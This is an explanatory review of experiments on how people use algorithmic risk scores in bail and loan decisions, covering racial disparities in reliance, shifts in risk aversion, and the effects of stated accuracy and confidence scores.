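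The gaps of 0.38 and 0.07 are also not directly comparable, because influence is measured from different starting points. In Update, the starting point is the participant's own first estimate, so the measure does not count it if that estimate is already too high for a black defendant. In the other conditions, the starting point is the Baseline average, so the measure includes everything that makes a participant's answer differ from that average. The measure is also much noisier in those conditions, which is why the gap of 0.07 in Update has a far smaller p-value than the gap of 0.38 in Feedback. Green and Chen calculate that Update reduced the influence gap by 81.5% compared with RA Prediction, but some of that reduction may come from the change of starting point. The deviation gap, which fell by 73.9%, is a fairer comparison because its formula is the same in every condition.

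The deviation gap in Feedback may be large because participants saw the defendants' outcomes one by one, noticed a racial difference, and adjusted their later answers to it. In the 2019 cases, 39.9% of black defendants and 21.3% of white defendants broke the terms of their release. Green and Chen did not test this explanation.

### Race or record?

In the 2018 cases, black defendants had 4.2 earlier arrests on average, and white defendants had 2.4. One third of the black defendants had previously missed a court date, compared with 19% of the white defendants. Participants might therefore have been reacting to criminal records rather than race.

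Differences in defendants' records seem to explain the racial gap in how far people deviated from the tool. When Green and Chen accounted for the rest of the profile, race was no longer significantly related to the size of the deviation. Participants went higher relative to the tool for younger defendants, those charged with violent crimes, and those with more arrests, convictions or missed court dates. The tool had already taken these facts into account, so a participant who sees a prediction of 40% and adds ten points because the defendant has ten earlier arrests is counting the arrests twice. Removing race from the profile would not prevent this double counting, which would still affect black defendants more because they have longer records on average.

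When the tool's prediction was higher, it influenced participants more for black defendants than for others with otherwise similar profiles. It also had more influence for defendants with more convictions and those charged with violent crimes. Participants may have expected police to arrest black people more readily, which would make a higher forecast of arrest reasonable. Green and Chen think this unlikely, because no participant mentioned it when describing how they had used the scores.

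The 2019 comparisons do not separate race from arrest record, although the difference in records was even larger. Black defendants averaged 4.6 previous arrests and white defendants 2.2. In the exit survey, 4.4% of participants said they had considered race and 2.2% said they had deliberately ignored it.

### Later attempts to find the same pattern

*Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) repeated the Update condition with the same 300 defendants and 220 new participants, who judged 50 defendants each. When the tool's prediction was higher than the participant's first answer, its influence was 0.35 for black defendants and 0.27 for white defendants, a gap of 0.08, close to the earlier 0.07. When the prediction was lower, its influence was 0.28 for black defendants and 0.31 for white defendants, but this difference was not quite significant. If the tool's prediction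 is 20 points above someone's first answer, an influence gap of 0.08 means they raise their answer by 1.6 points more for a black defendant than for a white one.

The deviation gap did not reappear. On average, participants' final predictions were slightly higher than the tool's for both groups, and the difference was larger for white defendants. Noti and Chen also found no influence gap among participants who received advice only when a system predicted that it would help them.

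Fogliato and colleagues' Pennsylvania experiment, which used different defendants and a different tool, found no racial difference in the tool's influence. The evidence for disparate interactions therefore comes mainly from one research group and one collection of court records. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) cites related research on real courts, which found that Kentucky judges ignored recommendations for leniency more often for black defendants than for similar white ones.

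Green and Chen suspect that the effect could be stronger in court, where a judge sees the defendant instead of reading the word "black" in a profile. An experiment without a risk tool suggests that making race more visible does not always strengthen its effect. In *Do I Look Like a Criminal?* (2020), Mallari, Tan and colleagues asked 1,600 Mechanical Turk workers to predict whether defendants from Broward County would reoffend. The profiles included the defendant's race, a photograph of a person of the same race, age and sex, both, or neither. Workers who saw both predicted a new crime for 53.1% of defendants, compared with about 55% in each of the other groups.

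Only women's answers changed significantly. Women also rated black defendants as less likely to reoffend than white ones, and did so again in a second study that varied race separately from the rest of the profile. Some participants may guard against prejudice when a study draws attention to race. If so, experiments with online workers could understate racial bias in settings where people are less careful.

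### How a fair tool can lead to unequal estimates

Suppose half of the black defendants and half of the white defendants in a court have a 20% risk, and the rest have a 40% risk. The tool predicts every risk correctly. Without the tool, people cannot tell the defendants apart and estimate 30% for everyone. When the tool's prediction is lower than their estimate, they move 60% of the way toward it for both groups. When it is higher, they move 70% of the way for black defendants and 50% for white defendants.

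| | Tool's prediction | Final estimate for black defendants | Final estimate for white defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-risk half | 20% | 24% | 24% |
| Higher-risk half | 40% | 37% | 35% |
| Average | 30% | 30.5% | 29.5% |

The average estimates now differ by one point, even though the groups are equally risky, the tool is exactly right and people showed no bias without it. A cutoff can turn this gap into a much larger difference in treatment. If the court detained everyone with an estimate above 36%, it would detain half of the black defendants and none of the white ones. In practice, estimates vary from person to person, so a cutoff would rarely separate the groups so completely.

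In this example, the estimates for black defendants are also more accurate, because 37% is closer to the true risk of 40% than 35% is. The unfairness is that higher-risk white defendants get lower risk estimates than equally risky black defendants. If the tool's higher predictions were too high, following them more closely would instead make the estimates for black defendants less accurate. An influence gap shows that people treat the groups differently, but not which group they judge less accurately.

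A tool can also widen racial gaps even when people follow it equally for everyone. Noti and Chen counted any estimate above 30% as a prediction that the defendant would break the terms of release. Their index combined how much more often people wrongly rated black defendants as high risk with how much more often they wrongly rated white defendants as low risk, weighting each gap by how common the outcome was. The index was 0.094 for people without advice, 0.152 for people in the Update condition, and highest for the tool itself, although the tool did not use race.

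This does not mean the tool was miscalibrated. Even a calibrated tool, like the one in Pennsylvania, will usually produce more false positives in the group that has the bad outcome more often, which here was black defendants. People who follow such a tool will make errors more like its own. So if a court's racial gap grows after it adopts a tool, the gap alone does not show whether its judges are following the tool selectively.

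### Do people notice when predictions are biased?

In the 2018 experiment, participants' fairness ratings were unrelated to the tool's racial gap in false positives, but participants had seen too few cases to measure that gap. *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy* (Mok, Nanda and Anderson, 2023) tested a much more obvious bias, though by gender rather than race. Its 179 Mechanical Turk workers saw ten loan applicants, five men and five women. Four of the five in each group had repaid their loans. For each applicant, workers saw a prediction, guessed whether it was right and then learned the outcome.

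Every version of the predictions wrongly rejected four applicants who had repaid. In the unbiased version, these were two men and two women. In the biased version, they were the only four women who had repaid, so the predictions were right for every man and rejected every woman. Mok and colleagues told some workers that the predictions came from a "statistical model" and others that the same predictions came from a "credit analyst".

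Workers rated the model as less fair than the analyst, by about a third of a standard deviation (*d* = −0.33), and were less willing to let a bank use it (*d* = −0.53). They rated the two similarly until they saw a mistake. When the first mistake came from the biased version, the model's fairness rating fell further than the analyst's (*d* = −0.43). When it came from the unbiased version, the difference was not significant. By the end, workers rated the biased analyst about the same as the unbiased model.

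The early drop is weak evidence that workers had detected a pattern, because one rejected woman reveals little about bias. Finding a significant difference in one version but not the other is also weaker evidence than comparing the two differences directly. A typical group had fewer than 50 people, too few to make that comparison precisely.

The workers' comments suggest that many did not detect the bias, or did not think it worth mentioning. Of the comments that Mok and colleagues could classify, eight of the 34 about the model and four of the 44 about the analyst mentioned unfairness. Two people who had seen the biased analyst reject every woman called the analyst fair. Another worker described a model as "most strongly biased regarding gender" after seeing the unbiased version. The workers rated predictions but did not decide on any loans, so the experiment does not show whether someone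 who considers a tool biased would correct for it.

### Telling people about the bias

In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested whether information about an AI system's racial bias makes people's decisions fairer. They recruited 48 Americans, with equal numbers of black men, black women, white men and white women. Each participant decided whether to grant parole to candidates whose criminal histories came from the Broward County records. To stop race from predicting reoffending, the researchers gave each history to black and white candidates of both sexes, and added photographs of unrelated people.

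Each participant made eight decisions alone, 16 with an AI recommendation to grant or deny parole, and 32 with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's supposed bias. The chart showed which group the AI disadvantaged, by how much, and how much each fact in the profile contributed. The researchers varied the order of the three conditions so that practice would not favour one of them.

The table shows the average gaps between black and white candidates in percentage points. The averages are based on the size of each participant's gap, not its direction, so that a bias against black candidates in one participant would not cancel out a bias against white candidates in another. The last row shows the accuracy gap that luck alone would produce if every participant were right 60% of the time regardless of race.

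| | Alone (8 decisions) | With AI (16 decisions) | With AI and bias chart (32 decisions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racial gap in accuracy | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Racial gap in share denied parole | 27.1 | 18.8 | 14.4 |
| Racial gap in false positive rate | 39.6 | 19.8 | 17.0 |
| Accuracy gap expected from luck alone | 27 | 19 | 14 |

Between the first condition and the last, the measured gaps in accuracy and false positive rate fell by more than half, and the gap in the share denied parole fell by just under half. All three changes were significant. But chance could explain the fall in the accuracy gap. A participant working alone judged only four black and four white candidates. Someone with no racial bias might easily be right about three of the black candidates and two of the white ones, a gap of 25 points. With 16 candidates from each group, chance gaps tend to be smaller. Daish and colleagues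 concluded from a simulation they ran beforehand that the different numbers of decisions would not significantly affect the results, but the gaps they found are no larger than those expected from unbiased participants. Giving everyone the same number of decisions in each condition would have avoided the problem.

Other results also show little evidence that the charts changed how people used the AI. Overall accuracy stayed at about 60% in all three conditions. Participants agreed with the AI in 58.9% of cases without the chart and 56.6% with it, a difference that was not significant. They correctly identified the amount of bias shown in the chart 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time. They also found the AI harder to use with charts, rating its usability 65 out of 100, compared with 73 without them.

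The researchers simulated both the AI and its bias. They made the recommendations right half of the time for each group and filled the charts with random numbers. Participants therefore had no real bias to correct, and they could not use a chart showing strong bias to tell whether the recommendation beside it was wrong. A real tool with a known bias would be a better test, because participants who understood the chart could use it to improve their decisions.

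## Does seeing a risk score make people more averse to risk?

A judge who puts a defendant's risk at 40% still has to decide whether 40% is too high. That depends on how bad it is to jail someone who would have caused no trouble, compared with releasing someone who then misses court or is arrested again. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, express this choice as a threshold. If *J* is the cost of jailing a person who would have kept to the terms of release, and *R* is the cost of releasing a person who breaks them, the judge should detain anyone whose risk is above

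*J* / (*J* + *R*)

If a wrongful release and a wrongful detention are equally bad, the threshold for detention is a 50% risk. If a wrongful release is twice as bad, the threshold is 33%. No dataset can show which threshold is right, because that depends on how much a society values liberty relative to safety.

A risk score might make risk seem more important than the other things a judge has to weigh, and so lower the level of risk at which the judge jails a defendant. If that threshold fell from 50% to 33%, every defendant whose risk was between the two would go to jail, although nobody's risk had changed and no legislature had voted for a stricter policy. Supporters of risk tools usually assume that a score improves the estimate of risk and leaves the threshold alone. Kelly Roberts Freeman of the National Center for State Courts said in Government Technology's *Risk Assessment Algorithms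 Can Unfairly Impact Court Decisions* that the tools inform judges but do not tell them how to use the information.

### Separating the estimate from the decision

Earlier experiments had found that risk scores changed the simulated sentences given by 83 law students and 340 judges. Green and Chen point out that those experiments could not show why, because a participant who gives a longer sentence after seeing a high score may have raised their estimate of the risk or started to care more about risk.

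In May 2020, Green and Chen ran an experiment on Mechanical Turk to separate these explanations. They recruited 2,685 people and analysed the answers of the 2,140 who finished and passed the comprehension and attention checks. Of that group, 1,040 judged defendants awaiting trial and 1,100 judged applications for government home improvement loans. Half of the participants in each setting saw the tool's risk score as a percentage, without advice on what to decide. The tutorial explained aims that compete with reducing risk, such as protecting defendants' liberty and helping low-income borrowers.

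A quarter of the participants predicted the risk of 40 people each. The other three quarters made decisions about 30 people each, either whether to release defendants or whether to approve loans. Everyone earned $3, and those making predictions could earn up to $1 more for accuracy.

Green and Chen asked each participant for either predictions or decisions, but not both. Asking for a prediction would have made people think about risk even if they never saw the tool, which could have hidden the effect the researchers were looking for. They therefore estimated each decision-maker's "perceived risk" from other participants' predictions about the same defendant or applicant. They averaged predictions by people who had seen the tool for decisions made with it, and predictions by people who had not seen it for decisions made without it. Each average came from about 18 predictions.

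### The model, worked through

Green and Chen then estimated how the chance of detention or rejection rises with perceived risk. They used a logistic model, which keeps every predicted chance between 0% and 100%:

log-odds of detention or rejection = *a* + *b* × *r*

Here *r* is perceived risk in units of ten percentage points, so a 30% risk is 3. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of *p* / (1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of detention or rejection. A higher *a* means harsher decisions at every level of risk, and a higher *b* means decisions depend more strongly on risk. The model also allows for differences between participants, between the people they judged, and between early and late answers.

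If the tool changed only people's estimates, *a* and *b* would be the same with and without it. They were not.

| | *a* without the tool | *b* without the tool | *a* with the tool | *b* with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detaining a defendant | −2.74 | 0.60 | −3.88 | 0.87 |
| Rejecting a loan | −4.15 | 0.60 | −3.41 | 0.65 |

For a loan applicant with a perceived risk of 30%, the log-odds of rejection without the tool are −4.15 + 0.60 × 3 = −2.35, which is a chance of 1 / (1 + *e*^2.35), or 8.7%. With the tool, they are −3.41 + 0.65 × 3 = −1.46, which is a chance of 18.8%. An applicant who seems equally risky is therefore more than twice as likely to be rejected when the tool is shown.

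| Perceived risk | Detained without the tool | Detained with the tool | Rejected without the tool | Rejected with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.6% | 4.7% | 2.8% | 6.0% |
| 30% | 28.1% | 21.8% | 8.7% | 18.8% |
| 40% | 41.6% | 39.8% | 14.7% | 30.7% |
| 60% | 70.2% | 78.8% | 36.3% | 61.6% |

Only the loan results look like greater aversion to risk. The perceived risk at which people were equally likely to reject or approve an applicant was about 69% without the tool and about 52% with it. These two figures are less certain than the rows for lower risks, because people who saw the tool rarely put an applicant's risk above 46%.

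For defendants, the equivalent point hardly moved, from about 46% to 45%. The tool made participants more lenient towards defendants whose risk they saw as below about 42% and harsher towards those above it, which Green and Chen describe as greater sensitivity to risk. They do not know why the two settings differed, but suggest that people may already think about risk when deciding on detention and may need a reminder when deciding on government loans.

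### What happened to defendants and applicants

The tool improved participants' predictions, raising the average prediction score from 0.72 to 0.75 for defendants and from 0.75 to 0.83 for loans. The next table shows what participants decided.

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants: average perceived risk | 40.6% | 38.9% |
| Defendants: share detained | 44.5% | 42.1% |
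| Defendants: gap between black and white detention rates | 8.8 points | 10.4 points |
| Loans: average perceived risk | 38.5% | 24.3% |
| Loans: share rejected | 22.1% | 23.1% (not a significant change) |

Only 15.3% of the loan applicants had defaulted, so participants without the tool greatly overestimated the risk. The tool corrected much of that error, but participants who used it did not approve more loans. The share of decisions that matched the outcome (approving applicants who repaid and rejecting those who defaulted) fell from 72.2% to 70.5%. Green and Chen put "accuracy" in quotation marks for this measure because a lender who approves a risky loan to help a poor family has not necessarily made a mistake.

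The wider racial gap in detention is weaker evidence. Detention fell from 47.7% to 45.5% for black defendants and from 38.7% to 35.9% for white defendants. By those averages, the gap grew from 9.0 to 9.6 points, which is less than the increase in the table, possibly because some defendants received more decisions than others. Green and Chen give no significance test for the change in the gap. The gap could also have widened without any change in how people use risk estimates to make decisions, because the tool lowered perceived risk by 2.7 points for white defendants and only 1.0 for black defendants. Earlier experiments also found unequal changes in estimates, such as disparate interactions.

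Green and Chen used simulations to isolate the effect of the decision rule. They fitted models of participants' predictions and decisions, then applied them to 4,231 other loan applicants and 4,375 other defendants. This let them calculate what would happen if the tool changed people's estimates of risk but not how they made decisions from those estimates, a situation no participant was in. Loan rejections would then have fallen from 22.2% to 14.9%. With the change in decision-making included, they rose to 23.2%. The paper's headline figure, an 8.3-point reduction in government aid, is the difference between the simulated rates of 14.9% and 23.2%, not an observed drop.

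For defendants, the simulated racial gap was 5.6 points if the tool changed only estimates and 7.5 points if it also changed decisions. As in the experiment, the gap widened because detention fell more for white defendants (4.9 points) than for black defendants (3.0 points). But this simulation also let the tool change how much weight people gave to race, age and criminal record when deciding, so greater sensitivity to risk may not explain the whole increase.

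The very small p-values for the simulated results are misleading. Green and Chen ran each simulation 1,000 times with the same fitted models, so the p-values account for random variation between runs but not for uncertainty about the models themselves, which is the larger worry.

### Did participants notice?

After making their decisions, participants divided 100 points among four aims that a judge or loan officer should consider. In the loan setting, people who had seen the tool gave an average of 39 points to the applicant's likelihood of paying, compared with 41 among people who hadn't seen it. In the detention setting, the averages for keeping dangerous people off the streets were 30 with the tool and 31 without it. Neither difference was significant. On a separate question, people who had seen the tool were slightly less supportive of basing decisions on risk, by about a fifth of a standard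 deviation.

Green and Chen conclude that participants did not seem to recognise the change. If judges reacted the same way, asking them whether a score had altered their priorities would not reveal it. But the points question was about what officials *should* value, which people can answer without describing what they have just done. Participants also had no way to notice a change, because each used the tool either throughout or not at all.

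### Other explanations

In Appendix D, Green and Chen consider four other explanations. The tool might have made people more confident in their estimates, affected predictors and decision-makers differently, added random variation to decisions, or changed how much people valued other aims, such as giving applicants the benefits of a loan. They rule out random variation because the changes in decisions were related to the changes in perceived risk. They consider a large change in how people valued loans unlikely, and add that such a change would affect applicants in much the same way.

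Green and Chen make a good case that confidence does not explain the loan results, since the model shows more rejections even at a perceived risk of zero. Participants who saw the tool did not report more confidence in either the loan or the detention setting. Green and Chen also use the loan pattern to argue that confidence does not explain the detention results, but this is less convincing because the two patterns are so different.

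The concern that predictors and decision-makers perceived different risks is harder to dismiss. Suppose the tool lowered predictors' estimates but had little effect on decision-makers, who were answering a different question and had no bonus for accuracy. The measure of perceived risk, which came from predictors, would fall while rejections stayed the same, so decision-makers would appear more risk-averse in the model.

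Green and Chen reply that almost half of the applicants whose perceived risk fell were rejected more often with the tool. For changes in estimated risk to explain this, the tool would have had to raise decision-makers' estimates for the same applicants for whom it lowered predictors' estimates, and Green and Chen find that implausible. But we would expect the same split if the tool had no effect on decisions. Each applicant received only about 40 decisions with the tool and 40 without it, so chance alone would move a typical rejection rate by several percentage points, up for about half of the applicants and down for the rest.

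Decision-makers still used the tool to some extent. When it was shown, applicants whose perceived risk fell furthest tended to do better than other applicants.

That last result could also occur if people compared applicants with one another instead of applying a fixed threshold, a possibility that Appendix D does not cover. For example, a person might estimate three applicants' risks at 50%, 40% and 30%, then lower those estimates to 35%, 25% and 15% after seeing the tool. If they always reject the riskiest of the three, their decision stays the same. But a researcher who assumes a fixed threshold would see that they first approved an applicant at 40% and later rejected one at 35%, and would infer that they had become more cautious.

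The loan figures fit this account closely. Perceived risk fell by 14.2 points on average. If participants had ignored that fall and kept rejecting the same applicants, the log-odds of rejection at any given perceived risk would have risen by about 0.85 (0.60 × 1.42). In the model, they rose by 0.86 (0.74 + 0.05 × 2.43) at the average perceived risk with the tool, 24.3%.

Participants saw applicants one at a time, so they could not have ranked all 30 before starting. But after the first few, they could have formed a sense of what counted as high risk. An experiment could test this by mixing the same applicants with either safer or riskier ones. People with a fixed threshold would reject the shared applicants equally often in both mixes, while people who rank would reject them more often when the others were safer. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*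 (2025) simulates judges whose response to a tool depends on how many people it flags, but it assumes this behaviour rather than testing whether people show it.

Ranking would not help the applicants, since a more accurate tool would still not get them more loans. But it would change the remedy, because a lender could keep showing the score and tell staff what share of applicants to approve or what level of risk to accept.

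**Less noise.** Appendix D also leaves out an explanation for the detention results. People who see the same percentage probably agree more with one another, and closer agreement can make decisions look more sensitive to risk. Suppose that everyone detains defendants whose risk they put above 45%, with or without the tool. Without it, their estimates for a given defendant are widely scattered, with a standard deviation of 25 points. With it, the standard deviation is 19. If the estimates follow a bell curve, the detention rates would be:

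| Average estimate | Detained without the tool | Detained with the tool | Green and Chen's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 27% | 21% | 28% without, 22% with |
| 60% | 73% | 79% | 70% without, 79% with |

The results in this example nearly match the real ones, even though nobody changed their decision rule. For a defendant whose average estimate is 30%, fewer people using the tool mistakenly put the risk above 45%. Green and Chen report a typical standard deviation of 22 points, the average of the two figures used here, but they do not say whether it was smaller with the tool.

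The averages are also noisy. Each is based on about 18 predictions and has a standard error of around five points, and this kind of error flattens the measured relationship between risk and decisions. If the tool made the averages more precise, the relationship would look steeper.

The example shows only that less noise could produce the detention pattern. The paper's model already allows for some participants being consistently harsher than others, which would remove some of the effect. Less noise should also have made loan decisions look more sensitive to risk, but the change there was small and not significant. If this explanation is right, the tool made decisions more consistent without changing anyone's priorities. Participants' decisions about defendants matched outcomes slightly more often with the tool (58.4%, compared with 56.7%), and the false positive rate fell from 26.9% to 24.4%.

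### Replications and later tests

As of December 2026, no independent team appears to have repeated the experiment, but Green and Chen repeated one of their own pilots to check whether the pandemic had changed participants' behavior. In December 2019, 240 people judged 100 defendants, and in May 2020, 250 people judged the same defendants. Detention rates for individual defendants were almost the same in both rounds (a correlation of 0.97), and the decision model did not differ significantly. This makes a fluke less likely in the detention setting, but both rounds used the same design, so any flaw in it would affect both. Green and Chen did no such check for the loan result, which is the clearer sign of risk aversion.

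A later model by McLaughlin and Spiess suggests one reason a score might change decisions. It assumes that a mistake is worse for the decision-maker if it went against the tool's advice, because of blame, an audit or regret. If wrongly detaining and wrongly releasing someone each carry a penalty of 1, and a mistake made against the tool's advice carries an extra 1, the threshold for detention falls from 50% to 33% when the tool recommends detention and rises to 67% when it recommends release. This resembles the detention results, provided people read a low percentage as advice to release and a high one as advice to detain. It does not fit the loan results unless people took even a 10% or 20% risk of default as advice to refuse. *Decision-aid or Controller?* (2023) briefly suggests that the loan results may arise because a loan manager gives too much weight to a small probability of default.

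Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, looked for a similar shift in a very different task. Their 290 participants saw sets of 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present. Some had no help, some received a yes-or-no recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some could explore the evidence with an AI's help but got no recommendation. The researchers measured each person's response bias with a signal detection index called the *criterion*:

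*c* = −½ [*z*(share of real themes accepted) + *z*(share of false themes accepted)]

A lower criterion means that a person says yes more readily. Compared with no help, the criterion was 0.19 lower with a plain recommendation and 0.34 lower when the recommendation came with an explanation. With help that didn't include a recommendation, it was 0.09 lower, which was not significant. Overall accuracy was about the same in every group, so a study that measured only accuracy would have missed the change.

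This gives some support to the idea that advice can change how people decide without changing how well they do. But a word puzzle has a right answer, which participants don't have to weigh against liberty or fairness. Participants without help were reluctant to answer yes, so if the AI answered yes more often than they did, copying some of its answers would have been enough to lower their criterion for answering yes.

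The closest test in a real court is *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025), which studied bail decisions in Kentucky from 2011 to 2013. Judges there could already see whether a tool rated a defendant as low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011, a new policy added a recommendation against money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. The risk calculation stayed the same, so if judges used the tool only to estimate risk, the recommendation should have made no difference.

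Judges chose not to require money from these defendants about 50% more often than before. Part of the increase may have come because the policy also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had not been doing. Albright estimates that judges had already used it in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the remaining cases, she attributes a rise of 30% to 40% to the recommendation itself among defendants near the line between moderate and high risk. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people with minor charges and no risk factors, whose low risk was obvious without a tool.

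Albright suggests that the recommendation protected judges from blame if a released defendant caused trouble. Mechanical Turk workers faced no such blame, and their tool made no recommendation. The Kentucky judges also became more lenient. Her findings show that advice can change real decisions without changing the estimate of risk. Because the judges had risk levels both before and after the policy, her study did not test whether a score alone would do the same.

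## Do accuracy figures, confidence scores and warnings help?

Telling people more about a tool might help them judge it better. A developer can state the tool's overall accuracy ("right for 68% of defendants"), attach a confidence score to each prediction ("right 9 times out of 10 for people like this one") or add a general warning that the tool makes mistakes.

An accuracy figure or a general warning is the same for every defendant, so it can help people decide how much to rely on the tool overall but not which predictions to reject. In signal detection terms, it can change their response bias but gives them no information that would raise their sensitivity. A confidence score varies from case to case, so it can show which predictions are most likely to be wrong.

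Even so, an overall figure can improve decisions. Suppose a person and a tool give different yes-or-no answers in 100 cases, and the tool is right in 64 of them, roughly as in the study by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues. Someone who switches to the tool's answer in 23 cases, without being able to tell when it is right, would be right in about 42 of the 100. If an accuracy figure persuaded them to switch in 60, they would be right in about 53. They would accept wrong advice 22 times instead of eight, but the right advice they no longer rejected would outweigh this. Switching every time would be better still. However, participants in that study saw the 68% figure and switched in only 23% of disagreements, so stating a tool's accuracy does not guarantee that people act on it.

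### Stated accuracy

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) tested how much a stated accuracy figure affects people's trust in a model. Participants did the speed-dating task that Lu and Yin later used, answering before and after they saw the model's prediction.

In the first experiment, 1,994 Mechanical Turk workers judged 40 speed dates. Some learned that the model had been right for 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of people in an earlier test, with a reminder next to every prediction. Others got no figure, but everyone saw the same 40 predictions. The figures were true, because the researchers had built four models that differed in accuracy on 500 other speed daters but gave identical predictions for these 40 dates.

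Over the first 20 dates, workers told that the model was 90% or 95% accurate generally followed it more than the other workers did. The stated accuracy accounted for about 6% of the variation in how often workers switched to the model's answer after disagreeing with it. Workers told that it was 60% or 70% accurate behaved much like those given no figure. COMPAS is right about 65% of the time, so an honest accuracy figure for a recidivism tool might make little difference to how much people follow it.

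Halfway through the experiment, a screen showed workers their own accuracy so far and the model's, which was always 80%. After that, the model accuracy stated earlier accounted for only 1.4% of the variation in switching. Workers in every group agreed with the model more than before, even those who had expected 90% or 95% accuracy. Yin and colleagues think workers were comparing the model with themselves. Only 68 of 1,994 workers had done at least as well as the model.

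Two further experiments varied the accuracy that people observed. In one, with 757 people, the model was right about either 11 or all 20 of the first 20 dates. People who saw a perfect record still followed the model more if its stated accuracy was 90% rather than 60%. Among those who saw it get only 11 right, the stated figure made no detectable difference. The other experiment, with 1,042 people, used stated figures of 50% and 90%, and gave everyone the same predictions for the last 20 dates. People who had seen the model do better earlier followed it more, whichever figure they had been given. The stated figure also affected how much people followed the model, even when they had seen it do poorly earlier.

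Twenty cases are weak evidence about a model's accuracy. A model that is right 70% of the time will get at least 16 out of 20 right about a quarter of the time, and a model that is right 90% of the time will get 16 or fewer right about one time in eight. A test on 500 people is much more precise, so workers who saw the model get 16 right should still have mostly trusted the stated figure, unless they suspected that the new cases were different. Yin and colleagues similarly warn that people may lose trust in an accurate model after a few unlucky predictions. But workers who saw a supposedly 90% accurate model get only 11 out of 20 right had good reason to doubt the figure, since a model that accurate would do that badly less than once in 10,000 sets of 20.

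The experiments show that accuracy figures affect how much people follow a model. But neither measure of reliance separates the model's right predictions from its wrong ones, so we can't tell whether people follow it in the right cases.

### Confidence in a single case

A risk percentage already works as a confidence score. A 10% risk of rearrest amounts to a prediction, with 90% confidence, that the defendant will not be arrested again, while a 50% risk favors neither outcome. Participants therefore had a confidence score for every case if they saw percentages, as in the experiments by Green and Chen, but not if they saw only "will" or "will not".

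A confidence score can show that a prediction is likely to miss the outcome, but not that the risk estimate itself is wrong. If the tool predicts a 70% risk for someone whose true risk is 40%, its confidence score is based on the same wrong estimate.

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested confidence scores on a task in which people could do nearly as well as the model. 72 Mechanical Turk workers predicted whether people in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year. Each profile listed eight facts, such as age, occupation and marital status, and showed how many out of ten people with each characteristic earned more than $50,000.

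After 20 practice cases, workers judged 40 more. For each, they gave their own answer first, then chose between it and the model's. Half of the workers saw a confidence score, worded as the number of times out of ten that the model was right about similar people. Half had to choose without seeing the model's answer, which made the choice a stricter test of trust. To include enough doubtful cases, the researchers drew eight of the 40 from each ten-point band of the model's confidence between 50% and 100%. The model was right on 75% of these cases and the workers on 65%.

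The confidence scores clearly improved calibrated reliance, which Green and Chen rarely found with risk tools. Without the scores, workers chose the model about equally often at every level of confidence. Seeing the scores made them choose it more often when its confidence was above 80% and, if anything, less often when it was below 60%. This held whether or not they could see the model's answer.

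Yet workers with confidence scores were no more accurate than workers without them. Zhang and colleagues explain that cases that were difficult for the model were also difficult for people. Workers were less accurate than the model at every level of confidence, although the gap was smaller when its confidence was low. A low score gave workers a reason to doubt the model's prediction but didn't help them make a better one. When the score was high, they usually agreed with the model already, so the score could change few of their answers.

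The arithmetic shows how little there was to gain. When a person and a model give different yes-or-no answers, exactly one of them is right. Suppose that, at a given level of confidence, the model is right in a share *c* of cases and the person in a share *h*. If the score leads the person to adopt the model's answer in an extra share *s* of their disagreements, without any skill at choosing which, then

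change in accuracy = *s* × (*c* − *h*)

If the model is ten percentage points more accurate than the person, and the person switches to its answer in an extra 20% of disagreements, accuracy rises by only two points. The experiment could easily have missed that, because it compared two groups of 36 people, and chance could move the difference between them by about three points in either direction. The formula also shows that relying less on the model when its confidence is low cannot help unless the person is more accurate than the model in those cases.

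Zhang and colleagues tried to give half of the workers an advantage by having them use a model that lacked marital status, the most useful fact. These workers knew it was missing, but this did not significantly change how much they relied on the model. However, the extra fact gave them little to add, because the model was right 83% of the time without it in a general test, compared with 84% with it. A low confidence score could be more useful to a judge who has important information that the tool lacks than to laypeople who, as in the Broward County comparison, have the same facts as the tool and make many of the same mistakes. Such laypeople probably would not gain this extra benefit.

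Later studies differ on how strongly people respond to confidence scores. *Engaging with AI* (2025) compared several ways of supporting decisions and found that confidence levels led people to follow correct advice more and incorrect advice less. This would be expected if correct answers usually had higher scores and people paid attention to the scores. But in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), where people and AI systems answered questions together, the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer.

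### When the confidence score is wrong

Zhang and colleagues checked that their model's confidence scores were calibrated, but many AI systems' scores are not. *AI, Take the Wheel* points out that modern neural networks often give wrong predictions with high confidence and right ones with low confidence.

To study the effects of false confidence, *Adjust for Trust* (2025) used a simulated assistant that overstated its chance of being right. For each question, the software picked a confidence score *c* between 50% and 95%. It then drew the assistant's real chance of being right from the range between 50% and *c*, with values near *c* the most likely. On average, that real chance is

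(50% + 2*c*) / 3

When an assistant of this kind displays 90% confidence, it is right about 77% of the time, and when it displays 60%, it is right about 57% of the time. The scores exaggerate most when they are highest. A higher score still means a better chance of being right, so people can use the scores to tell stronger predictions from weaker ones. But the scores can mislead people who compare them with their own accuracy. Someone who is right 80% of the time on a type of question should usually keep their own answer when the assistant displays 90%, but they would switch if they took the score at face value.

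People might learn to correct for poorly calibrated confidence scores. *Learning to Trust* (2026) tests this in an experiment where participants repeatedly used only an AI's stated confidence to predict whether it was right. If people can learn to correct for poor calibration, a less well calibrated system may be acceptable; otherwise, developers may have to put calibration first, even if that makes the system somewhat less accurate or fair. However, this learning depends on finding out whether the AI was right, which judges often do not.

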